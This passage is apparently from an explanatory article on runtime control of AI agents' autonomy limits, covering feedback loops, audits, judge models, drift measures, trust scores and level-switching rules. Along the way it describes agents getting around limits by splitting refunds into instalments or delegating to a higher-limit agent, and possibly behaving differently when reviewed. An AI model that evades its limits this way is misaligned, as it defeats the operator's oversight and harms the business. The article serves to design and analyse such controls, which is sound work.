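# Control-theoretic methods for adjusting the autonomy limits of AI agents at runtime

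## What an autonomy controller is and where the idea comes from

An autonomy controller is an automatic rule that changes how much an AI agent may do without a person's approval, using measurements taken while the agent runs. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing actions such as tool calls and observing the results. Its autonomy limits are the adjustable bounds that the organisation running it sets, such as which tools it may call, how much it may spend, and which actions need approval. The simplest practice is to fix these limits before launch. An autonomy controller instead adjusts them during operation, tightening them after problems and loosening them after a period of good performance. The methods for doing this predictably come from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurements of a system's output to adjust its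 settings. Much of the work that applies these methods to language-model agents dates from 2026, and researchers have mostly tested it in simulation or on benchmarks.

### A refund agent and its feedback loop

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that handles 1,000 cases a day and makes one decision per case. The agent may pay refunds of up to €50 without approval, and larger ones go to a clerk. A wrongly paid refund counts as a harm. The harm rate is the fraction of the agent's decisions that cause a harm, and the shop will accept 1%, or ten wrongly paid refunds a day.

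Engineers call the system under control the plant. Here the plant is the agent together with its environment: the customers, the order database, the payment system. The sensor is an audit team that rechecks the day's refunds every evening. The 1% is the target, or setpoint. Suppose the auditors find 18 wrongly paid refunds. The measured harm rate is 1.8%, and the error, which is the target minus the measurement, is −0.8 percentage points. The controller turns that error into a new limit. One very simple controller is

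$$L_{k+1} = L_k + K\,(r - y_k)$$

where $L_k$ is the limit on day $k$, $r$ the target, $y_k$ the measured harm rate and $K$ the gain, meaning how strongly the limit responds to a given error. With a gain of €10 per percentage point, the limit falls by €8, from €50 to €42. The actuator is whatever puts the decision into effect, in this shop a small program that writes the new figure into the agent's settings. Next day refunds between €42 and €50 go to the clerk, who should stop some of the wrong ones, and in the evening the auditors count again.

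Disturbances and noise both complicate this. A disturbance changes how the limit affects the harm rate, for example when a fraud ring discovers the shop or a supplier updates the language model. Noise changes only the measurement, as when an auditor misjudges a case. Chance acts much like noise. Even if the agent's underlying harm rate is exactly 1%, the daily count of wrong refunds typically varies by about three either way, so a day with 13 is weak evidence that anything has changed.

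Delay is a harder problem. Suppose the auditors need a week to establish that a refund was wrong. If the reading stays at 1.8%, the controller cuts the limit by €8 every evening. After seven evenings it has cut €56, more than the whole limit, and the effect of the first cut has still not reached the sensor. Control theory gives exact conditions for whether a loop like this is stable, meaning that it settles instead of swinging back and forth.

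The terms vary between books. *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*, by Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, uses "target system" for the plant, "reference input" for the target and "control input" for the setting the controller adjusts.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

The shop runs two loops. The fast loop takes seconds and repeats all day. In it, the agent reads a message, looks up the order and proposes a refund. A gate, the component that allows or blocks each proposed action according to the current limit, lets the payment through or sends it to the clerk, and the agent continues from the result. The slow loop runs once each evening and changes the limit.

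The gate has its own literature. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which an unverified, highly capable component proposes actions and a gate admits, modifies or rejects them. When the gate rejects an action, control passes to a certified fallback, a designated safe action such as stopping or passing the case to a person. One ancestor of this pattern is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified controller can override a more capable unverified one. The pattern is attractive because the safety argument is about the gate, so engineers can retrain or replace the agent without redoing the argument. However, the same paper argues that one widely used way of certifying such gates loses this advantage.

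The slow loop sets how much authority a running agent holds. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from access control, which determines whether one particular access is permitted. The two can fail separately. A faulty gate might wrongly allow a single €500 refund, while a faulty controller might let the limit rise gradually to €500 over a month, so that the gate correctly checks every payment against a limit that is too high.

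*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) treats the agent as the controller rather than as part of the plant. The agent controls the state of the task, which consists of the plan, the context and the tool results so far. At each step it chooses an action based on the user's intent, which serves as the setpoint, and an estimate of the current state drawn from traces and evaluations. The next state depends on the current state, the action and any disturbance, such as a tool failure. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is the control law. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the controller is the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and filters what comes back from the environment. The language model inside it is open-loop, meaning that it cannot correct itself without feedback from the harness. *A Control-Theoretic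 Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agency as decision authority over parts of a control loop, including its parameters, goals, tools and even structure.

Each of these descriptions has its uses, but a result proved under one does not carry over to another. A proof that the refund agent makes steady progress on a customer's complaint does not show that the refund limit ever settles. Telukunta and colleagues use both loops. For a whole fleet of agents, they define an error budget $B = (1 - \text{SLO}) \times N$, where SLO (service-level objective) is the required share of good decisions and $N$ is the number of decisions, and they make the level of autonomy rise and fall with the remaining budget. With an SLO of 99% and 1,000 decisions, the budget is ten, the same as in the refund shop example. Their equation requires only that autonomy never fall as the remaining budget grows,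 so the controller still has to be tuned.

An autonomy controller uses a conventional rule to govern an AI, whereas some other research on LLMs and control uses language models to help control physical machinery. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys both kinds of work. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), a language model receives high-level goals and issues commands to the actuators of a physical greenhouse testbed. In a more cautious design, the model adjusts only the parameters of a conventional controller that engineers have already certified. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) rates this design as the best trade-off between guarantees and capability.

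### Three older lines of work

The idea of shifting authority between person and machine during operation comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technology. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), written partly by people who took part in the events, recounts the history. Early designers followed Fitts, who in 1951 discussed which functions suit people and which suit machines, and they divided the functions only once. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described supervisory control, in which a person steers a process through an intermediary computer, and presented a ten-step scale of machine authority. In the mid-1980s Hancock, Parasuraman, Rouse and others proposed changing the division from moment to moment as the task or the operator's state changed, an approach that became adaptive automation. The US Navy paid for experiments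 with cockpits in mind. Adaptive automation at least partly relieved some known problems of automation: badly distributed workload, complacency, and pilots losing track of the situation. Whether the system or the user should decide to change the division remained an open question.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with separate levels for four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Separate levels help describe the refund agent, which gathers information, analyses it and chooses an amount on its own, but carries out the payment on its own only up to €50.

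One experiment from this period used a feedback loop in the full engineering sense. Pope (of NASA's Langley Research Center), Bogart and Bartolome (1995) let a measure of brain activity switch a task between manual and automatic operation. To find out which of several candidate measures best tracked the operator's engagement, they ran the loop with both negative and positive feedback. A good index should give stable operation under negative feedback, where the switching counteracts a change in the measure, and unstable operation under positive feedback, where the switching amplifies the change. This test needs no independent record of the operator's state. The ratio of beta power to the sum of alpha and theta power, three frequency bands of the brain's electrical signal, did best.

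Roboticists took up the same thought under names such as adjustable autonomy and sliding autonomy, because a fixed allocation of tasks did not suit situations that kept changing. (None of this is adaptive control, which in engineering means a controller that retunes itself. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, set out to sharpen such distinctions.)

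The third line is mathematically the closest. *Feedback Control of Computing Systems* (Hellerstein, Diao and colleagues, 2004) describes software that measures its own performance and sets its own parameters to reach an objective such as a response time. Abdelzaher and colleagues use IBM's Lotus Domino mail server as an example. Its administrators wanted to hold the number of active requests near a chosen value, but the setting they could change was a cap on connected users. The relation between the two kept changing, so the cap had to be updated almost continuously. The controller read the server's log, computed the error and added a fixed multiple of it to the cap, which is the same rule the refund shop uses.

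The most important thing for an autonomy controller to measure is whether the agent's actions were correct, which neither tradition had to do. Adaptive automation measured the human operator, and the mail server's controller read a number from a log. If an agent issues refunds, someone has to judge whether a refund was wrong, and that judgement often comes late.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

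In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) applied the idea of levels to language-model agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the invented shop.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The refund agent at this level |
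|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk decides every case, and the agent looks up orders |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time | Clerk and agent split the queue, and the clerk can take any case back |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and feedback when the agent asks, without taking over directly | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk how to treat an odd complaint |
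| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear a blocker or sign off a consequential action | The agent pays up to €50, and the clerk signs off the rest |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays any refund it judges due |

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They illustrate this by taking one agent through all five levels with the same model, tools and research request. If capability determined autonomy, an autonomy controller would have nothing to adjust.

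They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An autonomy limit can restrict either one. A numerical limit also allows finer adjustments than the levels do. With a €50 limit, the refund agent is at level 4. It would stay there with a limit of €20 or €200, and would reach level 5 only if no refund needed a signature. A controller can therefore adjust the limit in small steps within a level or move the agent between levels, and these two kinds of change need different rules.

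Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent or the environment changed. The certificate would set a fixed upper limit, and an automatic rule could adjust the agent's autonomy below it.

### What approvals and fixed limits cost

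Feng and colleagues raise the problem of rubber stamping at level 4. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was justifying a change to its product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code, but these factors do not explain the decline over a session as easily.

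In the refund loop, lowering the limit reduces harm only if the clerk catches the agent's mistakes. If clerks performed like those testers, they would stop about one in eight of the additional wrong refunds sent to them.

People also loosen limits by hand. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Anthropic adds that 43% of active command-line users have written standing permissions that in practice let almost any command run. In control terms, this is a slow loop without a sensor, in which the limit only loosens and does so according to the user's patience.

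Fixed limits avoid that drift but can become outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can change through a new model, prompt, tool or memory, and that its authority can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed. For example, a €50 limit that was sensible in March may be far too generous when the fraud ring arrives. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore treats access rights as valid only while the agent continues to meet the required measures of trust.

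*Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes a scenario similar to the invented shop, in which a support agent starts to offer partial refunds and goodwill gestures outside company policy. Its boundaries can widen in two ways. Either the agent asks and a supervisor decides, or the system adjusts them itself, for instance by control-theoretic methods. This is a position paper, and it covers the automatic route in only a couple of sentences. Claude Code already has a crude form of automatic adjustment, which returns it to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. It counts blocked actions and changes a limit in response, but it has no target rate, and it falls back on the same human review that did so poorly in Anthropic's own study.

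Few people object to tightening an agent's limits automatically, but some object to loosening them that way. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that software should never relax a threshold by itself, and that a violation should stop the agent and notify a person. Too much restriction does harm, but a person can reverse it by reviewing the blocked action and allowing it. Too little restriction may do little harm until data leaks or a fraudulent transaction settles, and then nobody can undo it.

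A rule that can only tighten the limit seems right for an agent that can delete a database. It is much less convincing for refunds, because each harm is small and the shop has already decided to tolerate ten a day. Even with the harm rate exactly on target, the count exceeds ten by chance on about four days in ten. A rule acting on each day's count would at first cut the limit that often for no reason, and no good day would restore it. A person would have to keep raising the limit, which takes the limited attention that the automatic rule was meant to save.

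## Choosing the limit to adjust and the signal to adjust it by

A rule that both tightens and loosens a limit needs a suitable limit and a reliable measurement. The refund shop's controller adjusts an approval threshold, but a designer could have it adjust other limits instead.

| Limit | What tightening means in the refund shop | Size of the steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority level | The agent drops from level 4 to level 3 and asks the clerk more often | A few large ones | One step changes many things at once |
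| Permitted tools | The agent loses the payment tool and keeps order lookup | One per tool | The agent may reach the same end with another tool |
| Spending or step budget | The agent may pay out €2,000 a day instead of €3,000 | As small as the shop likes | The budget can run out halfway through a case |
| Approval threshold | Refunds above €42 need a signature, instead of those above €50 | As small as the shop likes | It uses up the clerk's attention |
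| Weight on a safety penalty | Estimated risk counts for more when the agent compares actions | As small as the shop likes | It depends on the risk estimates |

The last of these, the weight on risk, affects how the agent chooses between actions. Suppose the software scores each candidate action as $u - \lambda r$, where $u$ is the estimated benefit, $r$ the estimated risk and $\lambda$ the weight, and picks the action with the highest score. Paying a refund at once has a benefit of 5 and a risk of 2. Asking for a photo of the damaged goods has a benefit of 3 and a risk of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 3 and 2.5, so the agent pays. With $\lambda = 2$ they are 1 and 2, so it asks for the photo. The choice changes at $\lambda \approx 1.33$, and adjustments that don't cross that value have no effect in this case. Unlike the other limits, the weight doesn't prohibit any action. If the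 estimate misses a risk, no value of $\lambda$ will make the agent avoid it.

A budget that is too tight can cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task, such as after it cancels an order but before it issues the refund. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) count it as a policy failure when an agent uses up its budget without saving any work. Their system steers the agent towards producing a draft or checkpoint as it uses more of its budget.

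### When tightening does not reduce harm

Feedback works only if tightening the limit reliably reduces harm. Let $h(L)$ be the harm rate that the shop would see in the long run if it held the limit at $L$. The controller needs

$$L_1 < L_2 \;\Rightarrow\; h(L_1) \le h(L_2)$$

and it also needs $h$ to rise noticeably somewhere in the range it uses. If $h$ is flat, the controller will cut the limit all the way to the bottom without any benefit.

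An agent that splits large actions into small ones breaks this condition. Suppose ten of the day's 1,000 cases are false claims for €120 each, and the agent, to close cases, pays in instalments whenever the limit blocks a single payment. With a limit of €120, the auditors find ten wrong payments in 1,000 decisions, or 1%. With a limit of €60 they find 20 in 1,010, about 2%, and with €40 they find 30 in 1,020, almost 3%. The shop loses €1,200 at every limit. Lowering the limit has raised the measured harm rate, so the controller cuts the limit again.

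*Governing What You Cannot Observe* gives a banking version. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest structuring, the offence of splitting payments to stay under a reporting threshold. The paper's remedy is to search the history of actions for such patterns. The shop could more simply apply the limit to the total paid per customer over some period.

An agent can also get around a limit by delegating. If the refund agent can pass a case to a second agent with a higher limit, tightening the first agent's limit only changes which agent makes the payment. Under the rules that Tripathi and colleagues propose, the second agent may use only the tools that both agents hold, its budget can only shrink, and any approval requirement still applies. In their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, and the agents still completed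 86.9% of tasks.

The condition can also fail if the extra approvals make the clerk less attentive, as seemed to happen to Anthropic's testers. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes setting separate budgets for reviewers' attention, cost and reliability when deciding how much autonomy a coding agent gets. The design draws on other people's findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

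Designers often assume the condition without checking it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* assumes that blocking more actions will move an agent's behaviour back towards normal, and leaves testing this on real data to later work. The refund shop could test the condition by randomly assigning customers to a limit of €40 or €50 for a few weeks and comparing the money lost in each group.

### Incidents and audits

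Confirmed incidents, such as a proven fraud or a successful chargeback, are the least ambiguous signal, but they are slow. According to *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, labels from fraud investigations and regulators arrive hours to months after the decision, and a delay of that length can make a feedback loop unstable. Incident counts also miss errors that go unreported, since a customer who receives €40 too much seldom complains.

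Audits are faster because the shop chooses when to look. The cost lies in the number of cases that someone has to check. For a random sample, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the standard formula

$$n = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\tau^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the true rate and $\tau$ the standard error that the auditor will accept. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To measure a harm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, the shop needs $\tau = 0.005/1.96 \approx 0.00255$, which gives about 1,520 audits. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 250 hours of work. The resulting interval still runs from 0.5% to 1.5%. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point either way would take 25 times as many audits, about 38,000.

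Finding no harms only puts a probable upper bound on the harm rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harms in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand cases without a harm therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 0.3%. When the shop gives the agent a new tool, the shop needs about 300 uses without a harm before it can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is under 1%. It needs more if the cases are related, as when one fraud ring sends 50 claims.

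Auditors can check a larger share of cases where they expect more errors, as long as they weight the results. Suppose the shop's limit had been €200 from the start. Of the day's 1,000 cases, 900 involve at most €50 and include five wrong refunds, while 100 involve more than €50 and include 13. The true error rate is 1.8%. If the auditors check 100 cases from each group and pool the results, they can expect a rate of about 6.8%. If they instead weight each group's error rate by its share of the day's cases, 0.9 and 0.1, they can expect 1.8%.

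Choi and colleagues use the same method, grouping cases by a model's stated confidence. The confidence figures do not have to be accurate, because they only sort the cases. The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which let them simulate thousands of audits. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equally from every group and 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to each group's size.

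### Judge models

A judge model is a second language model that reads what the agent did and evaluates it. It can check every case within minutes, which solves the cost problem and most of the delay problem. However, its mistakes are usually more common than the harms the shop wants to count.

*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations, compared safety verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5 with human ones. They matched in 269 of 300 cases, an error rate of about 10%. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 disagreed with a human on about 3.5% of 941 decisions, roughly as often as two runs of the model disagreed with each other. Even this lower rate is more than three times the shop's target.

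The effect of such errors depends on their direction. Let $s$ be the share of real harms that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the judge reports

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

For a judge with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.04$, a true rate of 1% produces a reading of about 4.9%. A controller that took this figure at face value would tighten the limit every day. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends estimating both error rates on cases that people have also labelled, and solving for the true rate:

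$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

The correction is sensitive to errors in $f$ when harms are rare. If the shop believes that $f$ is 3% when it is really 4%, its corrected estimate is 2.1% instead of 1%. If it believes 5%, the estimate is negative. Estimating $f$ precisely takes many human labels. Under the variance formula of Choi and colleagues, the shop would need about 8,060 labels with this judge to match the precision of 1,520 direct audits, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. In their experiments, with models checking each other's answers to exam questions, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark with images.

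A judge is more useful for choosing which cases people should review. In the example, it flags about 49 of the 1,000 cases, including nine of the ten harms. Auditors can check all 49 and add a random sample of the rest to estimate how many harms the judge missed. The sample is necessary because judges can miss whole classes of fault.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a gap in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They ran generated test conversations through it and had people review the transcripts. In one batch, the automatic quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a corpus of 220 conversations, 114 of the underlying judge's notes described problems with the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But the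 judge's scoring sheet had no category for these, so it put 113 of them under "brand voice", and its scores weren't connected to the gate anyway. The correction formula also fails when a gate reports zero, because the reading then contains no information about the true rate.

The faults that escaped most often involved several turns of conversation, such as an agent that lost track of what the customer had agreed to. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of coding agents, which did worst when they had to follow every action through a long log. Instalment refunds are a fault of this kind, because a judge that sees one payment at a time would pass each one.

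Judges can also raise false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an older model judged the safety of answers from agents with stored memories and produced 112 false alarms and two misses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists known biases of judges, including favouring answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers from their own model. The last bias matters if the shop uses the same model as agent and judge. The paper also cites judges that gave almost the same verdict every time but were still systematically biased, so repeating a judgement does not check its accuracy.

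### Drift

A controller can also watch the agent's behaviour without deciding whether any of it is harmful. The usual approach compares recent behaviour with a reference period. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of action $i$ in the reference period and $p_i$ its share now. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit.

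Suppose that in the reference month 70% of the refund agent's tool calls looked up orders, 20% sent messages and 10% paid refunds. This week the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx -0.168 + 0 + 0.330 = 0.16 \text{ nats}$$

or about 0.23 bits. Swapping the two periods gives 0.13, so the direction of the comparison matters. A tool that never appeared in the reference period makes the sum infinite, and engineers avoid this by giving every tool a small share in advance.

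Chance alone produces some divergence. For an unchanged agent with these three tools, a window of 200 calls would exceed about 0.026 nats only once in 200 windows, so 0.16 is a real change. (RiskGate, the system in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, sets its alarm levels by simulating an unchanged agent in this way.)

An agent's behavior can change without getting worse. In January, when customers return Christmas presents, the share of refunds may triple even though every refund is correct. For this reason, *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector for the influence of an agent's stored memories, records changed actions separately from changed outcomes. Harm can also grow without visible drift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins approving them for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit.

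Drift measures are most useful for changes that no rule forbids. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proves that a signal which records only rule violations cannot show whether an agent's overall behaviour still matches what the operator approved. In his simulation, the share of low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26% without a single violation. He also compared a frozen reference with one that kept updating. The detector with the updating reference lost sensitivity as the reference absorbed the new behaviour, and its score fell from 0.388 to 0.270 in about 40 steps. A frozen reference avoids this, but the detector will keep flagging a legitimate change until someone renews the reference. All his agents followed scripts or random draws, so it is still unknown how well the method works on a real language model.

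*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" in another sense, for steps that go beyond what the user authorised. It measures how often this happens. Across four repeats of the runs, the rate varied by less than two percentage points for every model. This count is much closer to a measure of harm than a KL divergence is, and a better candidate for a target. For the refund agent, a sensible response to a jump in KL divergence is to audit more cases that week and leave the limit alone until the results come in.

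### Trust scores

Many proposals combine several signals into one trust score. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, designed one for mobile networks, where one company's agent relies on another company's tools. Each tool starts at 100 and loses points:

$$S = \max\Big(0,\; 100 - \sum_i w_i p_i\Big)$$

Each penalty $p_i$ runs from 0 to 100, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. The penalties cover deviation from approved settings, access outside the tool's permitted scope, changes in network performance, inconsistent recommendations, and recent anomalies.

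In one example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update. The deviation in its recommendations carries a penalty of 60, which at a weight of 0.3 lowers its score from 100 to 82. A performance penalty of 40 at a weight of 0.25 lowers the score to 72, and an anomaly penalty of 15 at a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 69, just below the default threshold of 70 for closer monitoring.

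Sharma and colleagues chose the sum because it is easy to follow, but it doesn't show what went wrong. One access outside the permitted scope lowers a tool's score by 15 points, to 85, and so does a deviation penalty of 50. The breach might justify removing the tool at once, while the deviation might be a matter of tuning, yet the tool would still count as trusted in either case. The performance penalty also uses the absolute size of the change, so under the printed formula a 40% improvement lowers the score as much as a 40% deterioration.

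Small details of the formula can change the outcome. To avoid penalizing one fault twice, the scheme counts only the larger of two penalties that stem from the same action within 60 seconds. If this rule applied to the deviation and performance penalties in the example, the score would be 79 instead of 69, and the tool would not be monitored more closely. Sharma and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and tested the scheme only in simulation.

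A trust score also has no natural unit, so the shop would struggle to justify a target of 75, whereas it can explain why it accepts ten wrong refunds a day. If it uses a score, it should keep the components visible and let a serious violation trigger a response regardless of the total.

### What a tighter limit hides

Changing the limit also changes what the shop can observe. With the €200 limit, the shop had five wrong refunds among 900 small cases and 13 among 100 large ones. When the controller cuts the limit to €50, the large cases go to the clerk. If the clerk stops every wrong one, the harm rate falls to 0.5%, well under the target, although the agent is no better than before. Nobody now sees what the agent would have done unaided with refunds above €50, so statisticians would call those outcomes censored.

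The current audits are of very little help in deciding whether to return the limit to €200. The 100 large cases could all be right or all be wrong, so the harm rate at the old limit could lie anywhere from 0.5% to 10.5%. Choi and colleagues derive ranges of this kind for any set of unchecked outputs. Auditing more small refunds does not narrow the range, but raising the limit by a few euros at a time helps, because each step provides a new band of refunds to audit before the next increase.

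The clerk's decisions can fill part of the gap. Each large case leaves a record of what the agent proposed and whether the clerk approved it. If the clerk judges well, the shop can use the share of refusals to estimate how often the agent would have been wrong. But if the clerk caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the clerk would refuse about two of the 13 wrong proposals, and the estimated error rate would be 2% instead of 13%. The shop can measure how well the clerk judges by having a second person, who has not seen the clerk's decisions, recheck a random sample of approved and refused proposals.

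Recorded approvals don't show outcomes that appear only after payment. If the clerk refuses a refund, the shop never learns whether the customer was honest. The agent may also propose different amounts when a person will check them. To see the real outcomes, the shop could pay a few large refunds, chosen at random, without the clerk's review. At five a day, it would take about 35 days to estimate a 13% error rate to within five points, at a cost of roughly 23 wrong refunds of no more than €200 each. Nobody would run this experiment on an agent that can delete a database, so the only evidence would be proposals that people checked before the agent acted.

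## Moving an agent between levels of authority

Some limits can't be changed gradually. The refund agent either has the payment tool or lacks it, and the clerk either signs every refund or only the large ones. The controller has to decide when to switch such a limit, and the simplest rule uses a single threshold. Suppose the shop has two levels of authority. At the upper level, the agent pays refunds of up to €50 on its own, and at the lower level, the clerk signs every refund. If the harm rate exceeds 1% on one day, the agent works at the lower level the next day. Otherwise, it works at the upper level.

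### Why a single threshold makes the level flip

This rule would switch the agent between levels on almost half of all days, even if the underlying harm rate were exactly 1% at both levels, because the daily count of wrong refunds would often exceed ten by chance.

Better audits would not fix this, because changing the agent's level of authority changes the harm rate that the audits measure. Suppose the harm rate is 1.2% when the agent pays alone and 0.6% when the clerk signs. Even with perfect measurement, the agent moves down after a day at 1.2%, moves up after a day at 0.6%, and keeps alternating for as long as the shop uses the rule.

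The standard remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for lowering and raising the level. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The shop could lower the level when the harm rate exceeds 1.5% and raise it when the rate falls below 0.5%. The agent keeps its current level when the rate is between the two thresholds, so neither 1.2% nor 0.6% causes a switch. Hysteresis also reduces the number of switches caused by chance. With an underlying rate of 1%, the count exceeds 15 on about one day in 20 and falls below five on about one day in 35.

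Hysteresis still fails if the switch carries the reading across both thresholds. Let $y_U$ and $y_L$ be the harm rates at the upper and lower level, and let $\theta_{\text{down}}$ and $\theta_{\text{up}}$ be the thresholds for moving down and up. The level keeps cycling if

$$y_U > \theta_{\text{down}} \quad\text{and}\quad y_L < \theta_{\text{up}}$$

An agent with a harm rate of 2% alone and 0.4% under the clerk meets both conditions, because the clerk's corrections lower the harm rate that gets the agent promoted. The shop could lower the promotion threshold, or it could base promotion on a measure that the clerk's corrections don't improve, such as the share of the agent's proposals that the clerk refuses.

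Requiring several good observations in a row further protects against luck. An agent with a true harm rate of 1.5% will have ten or fewer wrong refunds on about 12% of days, but the chance that it does so on each of three given days is less than 0.2%. The requirement also sets a minimum time at each level, called the dwell time, which is the subject of theorems in stability theory.

### Demoting faster than promoting

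Requiring a run of good or bad days delays every change of level, and the delay does more harm before a demotion than before a promotion. If a fraud ring pushes the harm rate to 5%, waiting for three bad days instead of one exposes the shop to about 100 more wrong refunds. Waiting for three good days before a promotion takes up some of the clerk's time. Many designs therefore demote agents quickly and promote them slowly.

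*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, has four tiers and makes promotion slower than demotion, which it calls "asymmetry by design". It recommends at least three work cycles before an agent leaves the lowest tier, five before it leaves the second and eight before it leaves the third, so reaching the top tier takes at least 16 cycles. A critical error moves the agent down immediately, and so does an error rate above the threshold in two consecutive cycles. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. The agent also moves down if the team no longer has enough capacity to check its work, even if its error rate has not changed.

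Designers can also put the asymmetry into a trust score. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, do this in a system that authorises each of an agent's tool calls. The score $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and changes after every outcome:

$$t' = \begin{cases} t + 0.01\,(1-t) & \text{after a normal outcome} \\ 0.7\,t & \text{after an anomaly} \end{cases}$$

An anomaly is a call that the gate refused or a completed call that the surrounding software labels as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row lower a starting score of 0.8 to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third.

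The score recovers very slowly under these settings, taking 79 consecutive normal outcomes to rise from 0.560 back to 0.8. If 1% of outcomes are anomalies, it averages about 0.77 in the long run. The sample banking policy in the same paper requires 0.8 for a money transfer, so an agent that exactly met the refund shop's target would on average fall short. The shop would have to set the threshold with its tolerated harm rate in mind. In the 23 variants that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried, the full shutdown came after one to ten anomalies.

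### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

The most fully documented rule of this kind is the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), the subject of *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, from November 2026. At each interval $t$ it combines estimates of the agent's trust $T_t$, stability $S_t$ and risk $R_t$, all between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

$$g_t = 0.5\,T_t + 0.3\,S_t - 0.2\,R_t$$

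Five band edges divide the score into six levels. An agent starts at the level that matches its first score. To rise later, it needs a score at least 0.05 above the upper edge of its current level.

| Level | Matching score | Score needed to rise into this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
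| 5 | 0.80 and above | 0.85 |

The levels are abstract, with no permissions attached, and the researchers chose the weights and edges by design without calibrating them. TRAP goes through three cases in order at every interval:

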